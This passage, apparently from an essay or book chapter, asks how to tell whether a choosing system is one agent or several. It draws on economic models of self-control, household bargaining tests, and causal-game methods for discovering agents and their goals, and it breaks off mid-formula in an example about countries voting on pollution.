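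Augenblick and colleagues argue that people who expect useful news should want flexibility, so news wouldn't explain why those who cut their work also chose commitment. This is reasonable, but Strack and Taubinsky find that the data on commitment do little to narrow the range of time preferences that fit. Few people would pay even 25 cents for commitment, which is another reason for caution.

A better method is to measure choices against something whose value doesn't change with the news, such as a payment far in the future. Suppose the numbers in the snack example are dollars of such a payment. Someone who doesn't know how they will feel would pay 20 cents in advance to have the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, they would pay $5 if they felt overfed, and otherwise would need to receive $1 to accept it. The average is

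0.2 · 5 − 0.8 · 1 = 0.2,

which is the same 20 cents. For a time-consistent agent, the price in advance equals the average price on the day, even if the agent usually changes its choice. A series of selves who each put extra weight on immediate pleasure would generally give different prices.

Some experiments on effort already use money in this way and also ask participants to predict their later choices, to measure how far they foresee their own present bias. Cerrone and colleagues (2026) point out that these experiments assume people are equally present-biased, and equally aware of it, for effort and for money. This is a strong assumption, because many studies find present bias for effort but little or none for money.

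People may also change their plans because their forecasts were wrong. A single agent who is always too optimistic about next week will keep putting work off without any conflict between selves. Matthew Gibson and colleagues tested this by observing how people responded to information about their own past choices. The results ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency and were consistent with optimism. Optimism might also explain why few people take up offers of commitment.

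### One dieter or several

A menu is a set of options from which someone will choose later. The dieter who could commit to a healthy dish, commit to a fattening one or leave the choice open was choosing between menus. Choosing a menu is a cross-context choice, so it can reveal what people expect their later selves to choose.

We can give each dish a number u for how good it is for the dieter if she has committed to it, and a number v for how tempting it is at dinner.

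| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy dish | 10 | 0 |
| Fattening dish | 4 | 3 |

The economist Robert Strotz modelled people whose tastes change over time. In his model, the dieter who plans the meal cares about u, but a later self who cares about v chooses at dinner. If she leaves the choice open, the later self takes the fattening dish, so the open menu is worth 4 to her, the same as committing to that dish.

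Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explain the wish for commitment with a single preference over menus. They value a menu at

max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where each maximum is over all the dishes on the menu. The dieter picks the dish with the highest u + v, and resisting the most tempting dish costs her the difference in v. On the open menu, u + v is 10 for the healthy dish and 7 for the fattening one, so she eats the healthy dish and the menu is worth 10 − 3 = 7, as before, against 10 if she commits. So wanting to restrict one's later choices is not, on its own, evidence of several selves.

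Their theory does rule out some preferences. If the dieter likes one menu at least as much as another, she must rank the two combined no higher than the first and no lower than the second. This excludes a dieter who prefers the open menu to either commitment because she doesn't know what she will feel like eating.

The economists Roland Bénabou and Marek Pycia showed that Gul and Pesendorfer's single preference can also be interpreted as a conflict between a planner and a doer. In a simple version, the planner cares about u, the doer cares about v, and the planner has to compensate the doer for any temptation it gives up. The planner gives up 3 to get the healthy dish instead of the fattening one, so the open menu is worth 10 − 3 = 7 to the planner. For any menu, the planner's best result equals the value from Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. Unlike Strotz's selves, the planner and the doer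 are both active at dinner.

We saw earlier that the same choices of menu also fit a later self who may or may not give in. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, prove this with a version of Strotz's model in which people don't know what temptation they will face. To see how it works, suppose the later self picks the dish with the highest

v(x) + t · u(x),

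where t is how much this self cares about the original plan. The dieter doesn't know t in advance, and thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The later self takes the healthy dish if 10t is more than 3 + 4t, which is true when t is above ½. The dieter therefore expects the healthy dish half the time, which again makes the open menu worth 7.

This works for any menu. As t increases from 0 to 1, the highest available value of v + t · u rises from max v to max(u + v), so the total rise is Gul and Pesendorfer's value for the menu. At each t, the rate of increase is the u of the dish that the later self with that t picks. The total rise is therefore also the average u of the dishes these selves pick, which is the menu's value to a dieter who expects to become one of them at random.

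The models still predict different choices at dinner, and the difference grows if we add a pasta dish with a u of 8 and a v of 1.5. The full menu is still worth 7 in both models. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the dieter always eats the healthy dish. In the random version of Strotz's, she eats the fattening dish when t is below 0.375, the pasta when t is between 0.375 and 0.75, and the healthy dish when t is above 0.75, which happens a quarter of the time.

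Dekel and Lipman also show that the random version of Strotz's model has a unique representation. So if we assume that there are successive selves, we can work out from the dieter's choices of menu what those selves are like and how likely each one is. But the choices don't support that assumption, and in this example there would be a different possible self for every number between 0 and 1.

### Resisting a story

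Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, observed both which menus people chose and what they chose from them. Participants earned money for a tedious task that required attention. The temptation was to give up some of the money to read a personal story by someone else in the room. Toussaert asked them to rank three options: doing the task without access to the story, being free to choose during the task, and receiving the story for certain. She then used a random procedure to decide which option each person got, so she could see what people did when they had wanted to commit to the task without the story but were given the choice anyway.

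Between 23 and 36 per cent of participants, depending on how strictly she classified them, ranked having no access first, the free choice second and the story last. We would expect this ranking from someone who finds that it takes effort to resist the story but expects to succeed. Only 2.5 per cent ranked having no access first and the other two options equal, as Strotz's original model predicts for someone who expects to give in.

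Someone who expects to give in some of the time could also rank the free choice second of the three options. Toussaert therefore asked participants to predict what they would do if given the choice. Almost all the participants she had classified as self-control types predicted that they would resist. When they faced the choice, only one of them read the story, compared with over 20 per cent of the other participants.

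These results fit costly self-control better than they fit a tempted self who often takes over. They don't entirely rule out the tempted self, because a ranking doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one option to another, and even a 2 per cent chance of reading the story would be a reason to prefer having no access. Toussaert also found that participants as a whole performed worse on the task when they had the choice, which suggests that resisting takes effort, though she is rightly cautious about this evidence.

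The planner-doer model fits the results as well as Gul and Pesendorfer's single preference. If the planner always overrules the doer but needs effort to do so, people will want commitment, expect to resist temptation and then resist it. The experiment is therefore evidence against selves who take turns, but it doesn't show whether one agent is exerting self-control or two agents are struggling over each choice.

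Toussaert's participants ranked the possibilities and did the task in one laboratory visit, so they had much less time to receive outside news than Halevy's students did. Interpreting their rankings still requires assuming that they knew what would tempt them and how they would respond. Their actual behaviour supports this assumption for the self-control types.

### Separate memories

People in these experiments can usually remember what they chose before. But some people diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder report that in one identity they can't remember what they did in another. Their behaviour and sense of who they are alternate between two or more identities. Such people may seem to be the clearest human example of several agents taking turns.

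The psychologist Rafaële Huntjens and her colleagues tested these reports. In a 2003 study, patients learned a list of words in one identity, switched to another and learned a second list. Many said that in the second identity they did not remember learning the first list, but the patients' scores on tests of recall and recognition did not differ from those of people without the disorder. In a 2012 study, eleven patients took a test designed to reveal whether they recognised details of their own lives that they reported knowing only in another identity. The results indicated that they did.

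This doesn't mean that the patients were lying, because information can affect people's responses even when they aren't aware of remembering it. The studies also relied on patients to switch identities when asked, and the experimenters could not independently confirm that they had. The studies tested whether information from one identity could affect behaviour in another.

Even perfect sharing of memories would not show that there is only one agent. If the Day agent and the Night agent kept all their memories in the same notebook, Night would know that Day had ordered coffee for midnight, and why, but could still prefer tea.

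Completely separate memories would not show that there are several agents either. Someone who forgets each day's events overnight might want the same things every morning and make the same plans for the rest of the week. If the drinks system had the same amnesia but its utility depended only on when it drank, it would order tea for midnight whether we asked it at noon or at night.

Memory affects how we should interpret other evidence. Day and Night can't easily return each other's favours if neither remembers receiving one, so amnesia makes it harder for two agents to behave like one. Amnesia can also make one agent behave like two, for example if the agent cancels an order because it has forgotten why it placed the order. To learn whether a patient's identities have separate preferences, we would need to ask the patient in each identity what they would give up to benefit the other, as in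 the test with two refused offers. Huntjens and her colleagues studied what patients knew in each identity, which is a different question.

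## Households: tests where the deciders are known to be several

We know how many people live in a household before we look at what they buy, so we can use households to check our methods. A good test should find one decider in the purchases of someone who lives alone and more than one in the purchases of a couple. If it can't do this for people, we have little reason to trust it with Day and Night.

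Economists had a reason to treat couples as two deciders before they tested anything. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010) note in *The Economics of the Family* that general methodological principles may favour one household model over another. The unitary model, which gives the household one utility function, fits poorly with the principle that economic explanations should start from individuals. We have no similar principle for counting the agents inside a single system.

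### What one utility function predicts about prices

Suppose the price of tea rises and we give a household just enough extra money to afford its old basket. Any change in what it buys is then a response to relative prices, which economists call a compensated response. If the household has a single utility function, these responses are symmetric. A one-cent rise in the price of a gram of tea changes its purchases of coffee by as many grams as a one-cent rise in the price of a gram of coffee changes its purchases of tea.

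To see why, let e be the least the household can spend to reach a given level of utility. If the price of coffee rises slightly, e rises by the price increase times the amount of coffee the household buys. So the amount of coffee is the rate at which e changes with the price of coffee, and its response to the price of tea is how that rate changes with the price of tea. The response of tea to the price of coffee is found by taking the same two rates of change in the opposite order, which gives the same result.

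A couple who always reach efficient agreements maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, as Day and Night did when they had a contract. If the weights never change, the sum works as a single utility function, and the couple's compensated responses to price changes are symmetric. But prices may affect the weights. Suppose one partner drinks tea, the other drinks coffee, and the tea drinker gets more say when tea becomes more expensive and less when food does. The table shows the compensated response to each price rise, in grams per one-cent rise, when all three goods start at the same price. Where an entry is written as a sum, the first number is the response with fixed weights and the second is the effect of the change in weights.

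| | Coffee dearer | Tea dearer | Food dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee bought | −4 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Tea bought | 1 | −3 + 2 = −1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Food bought | 3 | 2 | −5 |

With fixed weights, demand for coffee and demand for tea would each respond to the other good's price by 1. Because the weights change, demand for coffee responds to the price of tea by −1, while demand for tea still responds to the price of coffee by 1. No single utility function over the three goods could produce both responses.

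The corrections have a pattern. The two weights add up to 1, so bargaining can change only one number. A shift towards the tea drinker always replaces coffee with tea and leaves food alone, whichever price caused it. Each column of corrections is therefore a multiple of the same list, (−2, 2, 0), and mathematicians say that such a table has rank one. For a couple, the full table of compensated responses has the form

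S = Σ + u·vᵀ,

where Σ is the symmetric table for fixed weights, u lists how purchases change with the weight, and v lists how the weight changes with each price.

Each additional member adds one more weight that can move, so with M members the correction has a rank of at most M − 1. A correction of rank two therefore implies at least three deciders. There may be more, because a member whose weight never responds to prices adds nothing to the rank. Testing this pattern requires at least five goods, because a rank-one correction can account for any asymmetry among four or fewer.

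The test can fail to detect that a couple is two deciders. Browning, Chiappori and Lechene (2006), in *Collective and unitary models*, point out that if both partners would spend an extra dollar in the same way, moving a dollar from one to the other doesn't change what the household buys. Its purchases then fit one utility function however the bargaining goes.

The test can also detect two deciders with exactly the same tastes. Suppose each partner spends their first $10 on bread and anything more on wine. If they split $20 equally, they buy only bread. If one gets $15 and the other $5, they spend $15 on bread and $5 on wine. So if prices affect the split, their combined purchases may fail the test.

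### Singles and couples in the surveys

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, derived the rank-one condition and tested it on Canadian household budget surveys by fitting a formula for how spending on each good depends on prices and the total budget. They couldn't reject symmetry for people living alone. They rejected it for couples, but couldn't reject symmetry with a rank-one correction. Kapan, in *Collective Households and “Unitary” Households, and the Role of Outside Options*, used a 1994 Turkish survey and reached the same two conclusions about couples in which both partners worked.

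This is the pattern we would hope for, but a badly chosen formula can produce asymmetric responses even if one person makes every decision. Singles passed the test with the same kind of formula, which makes this explanation less likely, but couples' spending might be harder to fit. Each Canadian survey also covered different households, so the analysis had to assume that similar households have similar tastes.

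Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2009), in *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making*, avoided both assumptions by testing each household separately and without a formula for its preferences. They used a Russian survey that recorded the same households' purchases eight times between 1994 and 2003. Their sample covered 21 goods, from bread to rent, and included 108 single adults and 148 couples, all of whom worked and lived with nobody else. A household fails the one-utility test if its purchases show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that it prefers one basket to another, yet it buys the second when the first would have cost less.

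All 108 singles passed, and 31 of the 148 couples failed. The test therefore never indicated a second decider in someone who lived alone, but it missed the second decider in 117 couples (79 per cent). If we used it to count the people in a household, a failure would be evidence of more than one person, but we would learn very little from a pass.

Cherchye and colleagues also measured how often random purchases would fail the test. For each couple, they simulated 1,000 sets of random purchases with the same budgets and about the same number of goods skipped. On average, only 12.6 per cent of these failed. If the same rate applies to singles, random shopping would produce about 14 failures on average among the 108 singles, so their perfect record is some evidence that they did not shop at random. The real couples failed more often than random shoppers would have, so their conflicts probably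 have a more systematic cause than carelessness.

All 148 couples passed a test for efficient agreement. To see how much freedom they needed to pass, Cherchye and colleagues tried a stricter version. In each purchase, one partner gets a fixed smaller share of the basket and the other gets the rest, but which partner gets the smaller share can change from one purchase to the next. Each partner's shares must then fit a single utility function.

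Suppose a couple spends $100 in each of two periods, and each time the other period's basket would have cost $99. No single utility function fits these choices, but two can, one for each partner, if one partner gets 49.5 per cent of the first basket and 50.5 per cent of the second. In the first period this partner has $49.50 and couldn't have afforded 50.5 per cent of the other basket, which would have cost almost $50. This partner's choices are therefore consistent. So are the other partner's, for the same reason with the periods reversed.

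| Smaller share | Couples who fail (of 148) | Random purchases that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (same as one utility) | 31 | 12.63% |
| 49.5% | 19 | 11.74% |
| 47% | 5 | 5.89% |
| 45% | 1 | 4.05% |
| 40% | 0 | 2.15% |
| 0% (taking turns) | 0 | 0.05% |

Twelve of the 31 couples therefore need only a tiny change in shares, which suggests that their conflicts involved a percent or two of spending. Errors in the data could easily be that large, since the prices are regional averages. But the singles' data have the same weakness and none of the singles failed, so errors could explain the difference only if they were worse for couples.

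The last row of the table is the closest to the drinks system. All 148 couples fit the assumption that one partner decides each purchase alone, but so would about 1,999 of every 2,000 households that shopped at random. Cherchye and colleagues give more weight to the chance that at least one household in the whole sample would fail the test if they all shopped at random, which is 96 per cent for shares of 40 and 60 per cent. That figure is high mostly because there are 148 households, each with only a 2.15 per cent chance of failing. It is useful for testing a theory about couples in general, but it doesn't help us count the deciders in a single household.

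They also tried letting the shares change only when a couple's purchases would otherwise conflict. All the couples still fit turn-taking, and the test now rejects 10.4 per cent of random purchases. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the 117 couples who already fit one utility function. The new rule doesn't let their shares change, so for them the test is just the one-utility test, and they alone would account for about 10 percentage points. We learn little more about whether the other 31 couples take turns.

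Even with more purchases, it could be hard to tell taking turns from deciding together. Suppose one partner shops on three days in ten and the second on the rest, with the same budget each day, and each buys only what they want for themselves. Over a month, their total purchases are the same as if they had agreed to give the first partner 30 per cent of the money. To tell the difference, we would need to know who shopped on which day.

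*Collective Household Consumption Behavior* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2010), a review by the same economists, acknowledges that the general model of efficient agreement may fit couples only because it rules out so little behaviour. It shows that the tests become much more powerful if the survey also records who consumed what. We lack this kind of information for a system whose possible agents share one body.

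### Who receives the money

Economists can also look for several deciders by studying shifts in power within the household. A distribution factor affects the partners' bargaining weights but not their tastes, prices or total budget. Examples include divorce law and each partner's share of the household's income. On the usual unitary view, it shouldn't matter which partner receives the money if the total is the same. Economists call this income pooling.

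If two partners reach an efficient agreement, every distribution factor must also change spending on different goods in the same proportions, because all the factors work through the same bargaining weight. Suppose that paying a benefit to the wife instead of the husband raises spending on her clothes by $4 and lowers spending on his tobacco by $2. A new divorce law that raises spending on her clothes by $2 should then lower spending on his tobacco by $1.

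*Income and Outcomes* (Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues, 1994) found that, among Canadian couples without children, household spending on each partner depends on the partners' relative incomes and ages and on the couple's lifetime wealth. However, people with higher incomes may need more expensive clothes for work, which would affect spending even if the household had a single decider.

A change in the law gives better evidence, because couples don't choose it. In the late 1970s, Britain replaced a tax allowance for children, which mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a cash benefit paid to mothers. In 1997 Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales reported that families then spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. But Julie Hotchkiss later found a similar shift towards women's clothing among couples without children, whom the reform didn't affect,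 so clothing habits may have been changing for everyone.

Orazio Attanasio and Valérie Lechene (2014) had a better comparison group because the Mexican government had randomly chosen which villages would first receive a cash programme that paid mothers. Families usually spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they become richer, but the families in the programme didn't. Attanasio and Lechene used a second distribution factor, the relative size of the husband's and wife's family networks, to test whether both factors worked through one bargaining weight, and could not reject that they did. But the programme also required school attendance and health appointments and gave mothers advice about nutrition, which might have changed what families wanted to buy even if each had only one decider.

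Even a perfect experiment would leave another possibility open. In *Collective and unitary models*, Browning and colleagues ask separately whether it matters who receives the money and whether price responses are symmetric. The answers depend on what can change the bargaining weight, except in special cases such as when partners would spend an extra dollar in the same way.

| What changes the weight | Do distribution factors matter? | Are price responses symmetric? |
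|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Yes |
| Distribution factors only | Yes | Yes |
| Prices and total spending only | No | No |
| All of these | Yes | No |

In the second row, the couple's purchases fit one utility function for each value of the distribution factors, so we can describe the couple as one decider who wants different things depending on who receives the money. This is our context-dependent utility U(x, k), where k is now the person paid. Browning and colleagues therefore propose calling this case unitary. They emphasise that rejecting income pooling does not mean rejecting the unitary model, although many economists have treated it as if it did. In the third row, there are two deciders, but who earns the money makes no difference to what they buy.

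We could avoid this conclusion by assuming that people's tastes don't depend on which partner receives the money. That is reasonable for a windfall paid to one partner. But Browning and colleagues note that for most characteristics used in these studies, we can argue equally well that they affect tastes or bargaining. A large age difference, for example, might give one partner more power or change what the couple enjoy doing together.

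Asymmetric price responses are stronger evidence, but using them requires a similar assumption. If k includes prices and total spending, the couple's weighted sum is again a single function U(x, k), and one decider with that utility would make the same purchases. Economists exclude this decider by assuming that the price of tea doesn't change how much anyone likes it. That assumption is usually right, though some people like wine more when they know it was expensive.

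If the couple's responses fit the rank-one pattern, context seems to change only the balance between two fixed utilities. But those utilities needn't belong to two people. Someone who lives alone might care about both health and pleasure, and give more weight to health when healthy food is cheap. Their purchases would follow the same pattern. The Russian singles' perfect record suggests that such shifts aren't common or large, at least over 21 goods and eight observations.

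The bargaining weights don't show who has the power, either. Suppose one partner makes all the decisions but cares half as much about the other's utility as about their own. That partner maximises their own utility plus half of the other's, which is equivalent to giving the two utilities weights of ⅔ and ⅓. Two selfish partners who bargained to those weights would buy the same things.

### Couples who change their plans

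A couple can also appear inconsistent over time when neither partner is. Suppose they can choose between $100 this year and $125 next year to spend on something they share. One partner doesn't discount the future at all, and the other halves the value of anything for each year of delay. If their utilities are proportional to the money and have equal weight, taking $100 now is worth 100 + 100 = 200 and waiting is worth 125 + 62.5 = 187.5, so they take the $100.

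If both payments are moved a year later, $100 next year is worth 100 + 50 = 150 to the partners today, and $125 in two years is worth 125 + 31.25 = 156.25, so they plan to wait. Next year they will stick to this plan if they keep their original agreement, in which the impatient partner's utility counts for half as much by then. But if they renegotiate and give each other equal weight again, they will face the first choice again and take the $100. An observer who thought there was one decider would probably call this reversal present bias.

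Abi Adams, Laurens Cherchye, Bram De Rock and Ewout Verriest applied this idea to a Spanish household panel in 2014. They could explain couples' apparently inconsistent choices without inconsistency in either partner, if the partners had different discount rates and could renegotiate. This explanation is attractive because we know there are two people. But allowing two discount rates and changes in each partner's weight also makes the data easier to fit, and one person with a patient motive and an impatient one could behave the same way.

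An earlier paper, *Commitment in intertemporal household consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, 2010), asked how long couples keep to their agreements. Under full commitment the bargaining weights never change, while under limited commitment they stay fixed for a while and then change. In Russian household data, limited commitment gave the best balance between fitting real purchases and ruling out random ones. Testing all the periods together was also considerably more powerful than testing each one separately.

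These tests assume that households know all their future prices and incomes and can borrow or save freely. That is a lot to assume of Russian households, and Cherchye and colleagues call these assumptions very strong. If one partner unexpectedly loses their job and the couple spends less, the test may count the change as a new bargain between them. Unexpected news caused the same problem in Halevy's experiment.

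### Tastes before and after pairing up

Economists often use data on single people to work out what the members of a couple want. This works only if living with a partner doesn't change people's tastes. *It's complicated* (Hubner, 2026) tests this assumption without following anyone from single life into a relationship.

The simplest case compares one couple with one single man and one single woman. We first check that the couple's purchases fit an efficient agreement. Then we check again, this time assuming that the husband has the preferences revealed by the single man's purchases and the wife has those revealed by the single woman's. If the couple's purchases no longer fit, at least one spouse must have different preferences from the single person of the same sex.

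One mismatch isn't surprising, because people differ. Hubner therefore compares whole populations. If pairing up doesn't change people's tastes, there must be enough single people with each kind of preference to account for the preferences found in couples. The comparison allows for the way people choose partners, but assumes they care about a partner's characteristics and not about exactly who the partner is. Hubner rejects stable preferences in Dutch, Russian and Spanish panels. The result could still be wrong if people who pair up were already different in ways the assumptions don't allow.

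Cherchye and colleagues took the Russian singles' perfect record as evidence that individual tastes stayed constant over the survey, so that couples' inconsistent choices must come from changes in bargaining weights. But if Hubner is right that living with someone can change a person's tastes, singles are a less reliable guide to couples, whose tastes may keep changing during the relationship. Some of the 31 couples may then have failed the one-utility test because one partner's tastes changed, even if their bargaining weights never did.

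## Intervening on goals in causal models

A mechanism intervention changes what a part of a system aims at or how it decides, rather than one of its actions. An experimenter can sometimes do this with an artificial system, whereas nobody can change what a husband wants, leave the rest of the marriage alone, and see what the couple buys next. Ordinary choices show what a system does with the payoffs it has, and mechanism interventions can also show what it would do with different payoffs, including ones it would never otherwise meet.

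### Games with adjustable parts

A causal model represents a system as variables joined by arrows, with an arrow from X to Y if changing X can change Y. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds to this players who make decisions and receive payoffs, and calls the result a causal game.

In one of their examples, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer the worker a job, with access to their education but not their temperament. A job adds 5 to the worker's utility, and studying subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 if it hires a hard worker, loses 2 if it hires a lazy one, and loses 1 if it turns a hard worker away.

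The arrows between these variables don't show how the players choose, so Hammond and colleagues give each variable a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on its causes. For a decision, the mechanism is a decision rule such as "hire only graduates". For temperament, it is the share of workers who are hard-working, and for a payoff, it is the list of amounts. Arrows between mechanisms show what each player takes into account when choosing a rule. Modellers also have to specify how the players choose, and they usually assume that each gives a best response, the rule with the highest expected payoff given all the other mechanisms.

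An intervention reveals the firm's goal only if it comes early enough for the firm to respond. Suppose nobody goes to university and half of the workers are hard-working. Hiring everyone earns the firm ½ · 3 − ½ · 2 = 0.5 per applicant, and hiring nobody loses it 0.5. If we then reduce the share of hard workers to a tenth, hiring everyone loses 1.5 per applicant and hiring nobody loses only 0.1. The firm stops hiring if it learns of the change before it settles on a rule, but goes on hiring everyone at a loss if its rule is already fixed.

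If we hold the firm's hiring rule fixed, changing the firm's profits doesn't change the worker's best choice, because the worker needs to know whom the firm will hire but not how much it earns by hiring them. A selfish player responds to another player's payoffs only if those payoffs change what the other player does.

### What the mouse is after

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses mechanism interventions to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

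Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability

0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.7,

and going left finds it with probability 0.3. If we start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this, it will go left. It will also go left if we leave the cheese alone but change the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

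The mouse responds to both changes but cares only about the cheese. We can check this by making the mouse's chance of getting cheese the same in every square, so that it has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. Kenton and colleagues treat a variable as a goal of a decision if the decision rule responds to changes in the variable's mechanism even when the variable affects nothing else, and stops responding if we cut the decision off from all its effects.

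The procedure then sorts the decisions and goals into agents, assigning two decisions to the same agent if a chain of these links connects them. It has been proven to find the right agents under five assumptions, including that every agent gives a best response in every situation and that the experimenter can set each mechanism freely.

### Changing what pays at night

We can now repeat the offer of steeped tea and vary the reward. Steeping the tea at noon lowers the drinks system's daytime reward by 2 and raises its night-time reward by g, which was 5 before. We tell the system each new value of g before it chooses. A single agent with weights w_D and w_N steeps the tea if w_N · g is more than 2w_D, so it switches from refusing to accepting when g passes 2w_D/w_N. If it cares three times as much about the day as about the night, it refuses at 5 and accepts above 6. A selfish Day agent refuses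 however large g is.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure would therefore link the noon decision to the night-time payoff if there is a single agent, but not if Day and Night are selfish. We also learn the exchange rate itself from the value of g at which the system's choice changes, whereas a refusal at g = 5 only gave a limit on it.

But we have to control what happens at night. Suppose Night has to walk to the kitchen to drink the tea, and the walk lowers its utility by 3. While there, it refills the coffee machine, which raises Day's utility by 4. If the tea is worth nothing to Night, Night stays away and Day has no reason to steep any. If the tea is worth 5 to Night, Night will come whenever there is a jar, so a selfish Day agent will steep the tea, losing 2 from the effort and gaining 4 from the refill. Changing how much Night values the tea has changed what Day does at noon, even though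 Day doesn't care about Night.

We can rule out this explanation by fixing Night's rule, for instance by programming the system to visit the kitchen at night exactly when there is a jar. A selfish Day agent then steeps the tea regardless of what it is worth to Night. A single agent that weighs day and night equally values steeping at −2 − 3 + 4 + g = g − 1, so it steeps the tea when g = 5 but not when g = 0.

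| | Night free to adapt: g = 0, then g = 5 | Night's rule fixed: g = 0, then g = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, equal weights | No jar, then jar | No jar, then jar |
| Two selfish agents | No jar, then jar | Jar, then jar |

So the test is whether noon behaviour responds to night-time payoffs while night-time behaviour stays fixed. A negative result can also mislead, since a single agent won't respond if it hasn't learned that g has changed. Even after a clear negative result, we could still describe the system as one agent whose utility depends on the choice context, but that would again only rename Day and Night.

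The procedure can mistake two agents for one when one cares about the other. If Day gives Night's utility any weight, it will steep the tea for a large enough g, and the procedure will count Day and Night as one agent even if Night gives Day's utility no weight. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar failure in a model of a robot that helps a human. Only the human knows what they want, so the robot has to infer it from the human's actions. Both have the same utility function, and the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues call incorrect.

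We can partly fix this by running the test in both directions, with all losses and gains falling on the same future Wednesday so that impatience doesn't matter. Suppose Day values one unit of gain to Night as much as *a* units of its own, and Night values one unit of gain to Day as much as *b* units of its own. If each job means a loss of 2 for whoever does it, Day starts helping when Night's gain passes 2/*a*, and Night starts helping when Day's gain passes 2/*b*. The product of these thresholds is 4/(*ab*). For a single agent with weights w_D and w_N, the thresholds are 2w_D/w_N and 2w_N/w_D, so their product is always 4. If *a* and *b* are both 0.3, the product is about 44, and we can tell that Day and Night don't share one set of weights. But we can't distinguish them from a single agent when *ab* = 1, as happens if each cares about the other as much as about itself.

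The original drinks system, which has no jars to steep, is an even harder case. Its choice of drink by day or at night affects only the payoff for that period, so the procedure finds no link between the two decisions and reports two agents. But it would also report two agents for a single agent that cares about both payoffs, because that agent would make each decision without regard to the other. Kenton and colleagues say that no experiment could show whether separate agents made such independent decisions, and they assume that only separate agents decide independently. The answer of two agents for the original drinks system is therefore an assumption rather than a finding.

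### An agent relative to a utility

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) argue that we can treat a group of agents as one agent if doing so predicts what the group does, including after interventions.

They define an agent relative to a utility function and a notion of rationality. Whatever the other mechanisms are, the agent's decision rule must be one that this notion of rationality allows for that utility function. If the notion is best response, the rule must maximise expected utility given those mechanisms.

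If any utility function is allowed, everything counts as an agent, even a rock, because a constant utility function makes all outcomes equally good and so makes every rule a best response. This construction is even simpler than Shah's, which gives a policy a utility function that rewards it for whatever it does. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

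Requiring behaviour to depend on the other mechanisms excludes the rock, but it doesn't exclude every system whose utility function predicts nothing. A vending machine that jams in a different way each time someone changes its prices still meets the definition, because its behaviour depends on the other mechanisms and maximises a constant utility, as any behaviour does. To exclude it, we would also have to require a utility function that predicts something.

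Jørgensen and colleagues use abstraction to compare descriptions at different levels of detail. They match parts of a detailed model to parts of a simpler one, then translate both the values and the interventions. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the intervention first and making it in the simpler model. This requirement is much more demanding than matching observed behaviour. They prove, under some conditions on the translation, that a non-trivial agent can't emerge from parts whose mechanisms never respond to anything else.

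Two agents with the same utility function may still fail to be one agent in this sense. One of the paper's examples works like Day and Night's choice of suppliers. Both agents get 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If each makes its best response to the other's choice, they can get stuck choosing 0. A single agent choosing for both would always get 2, so the one-agent model is not a valid abstraction. It becomes valid if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice, because both then choose 1. The number of agents can therefore depend on how they reason, even when their utility function stays the same.

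The one-agent model is a valid abstraction of the original drinks system. As long as neither decision affects the other context, a single agent that cares about both contexts would pick the same drinks as Day and Night do separately, no matter how we change the payoffs for drinks. So we can't tell the two descriptions apart by changing the payoffs either.

### Actor and critic

Some AI systems learn by combining an "actor", which chooses actions, with a "critic", which predicts how much reward each action will bring. In Kenton and colleagues' model, the actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the action the actor takes, and the critic's utility is higher the closer that prediction is to the real reward.

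Suppose there are two actions and two states, good and bad. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability 0.7, and action 0 with probability 0.2. The reward arrives with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one. An accurate critic predicts a reward probability of 0.7 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.66 for action 1 and 0.26 for action 0, so the actor takes action 1. If we swap the two actions' probabilities of leading to the good state, the critic swaps its predictions and the actor changes to action 0. But if we freeze the critic before the swap, the actor keeps taking action 1, because its utility depends only on the critic's prediction.

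Kenton and colleagues' procedure therefore finds two agents with different goals. Kenton and colleagues also drew a simpler model with only the action, the state and the reward, in which a single agent pursues the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. An actor with an accurate critic takes the same action as a single reward-seeker would, whatever the probabilities of the states and rewards.

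So the same system can be two agents at one level of detail and one agent at another. The choice of model matters in practice. Kenton and colleagues describe an apparently reasonable diagram in which the critic is the only agent, but a standard analysis of it would lead us to conclude, wrongly, that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. The one-agent model with the reward as its goal correctly shows that it is.

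The one-agent model has no critic, however, so none of its interventions corresponds to freezing the critic. If the model ought to handle that intervention, it fails, because it wrongly predicts that the system will change to action 0. The proof that the system is one agent depends on excluding this intervention.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely groups behave like single agents. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, the smallest with 99 and the largest with 412. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen i of country c has utility

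a_i · q_c − b_i · q_c² − d_i · Q²,

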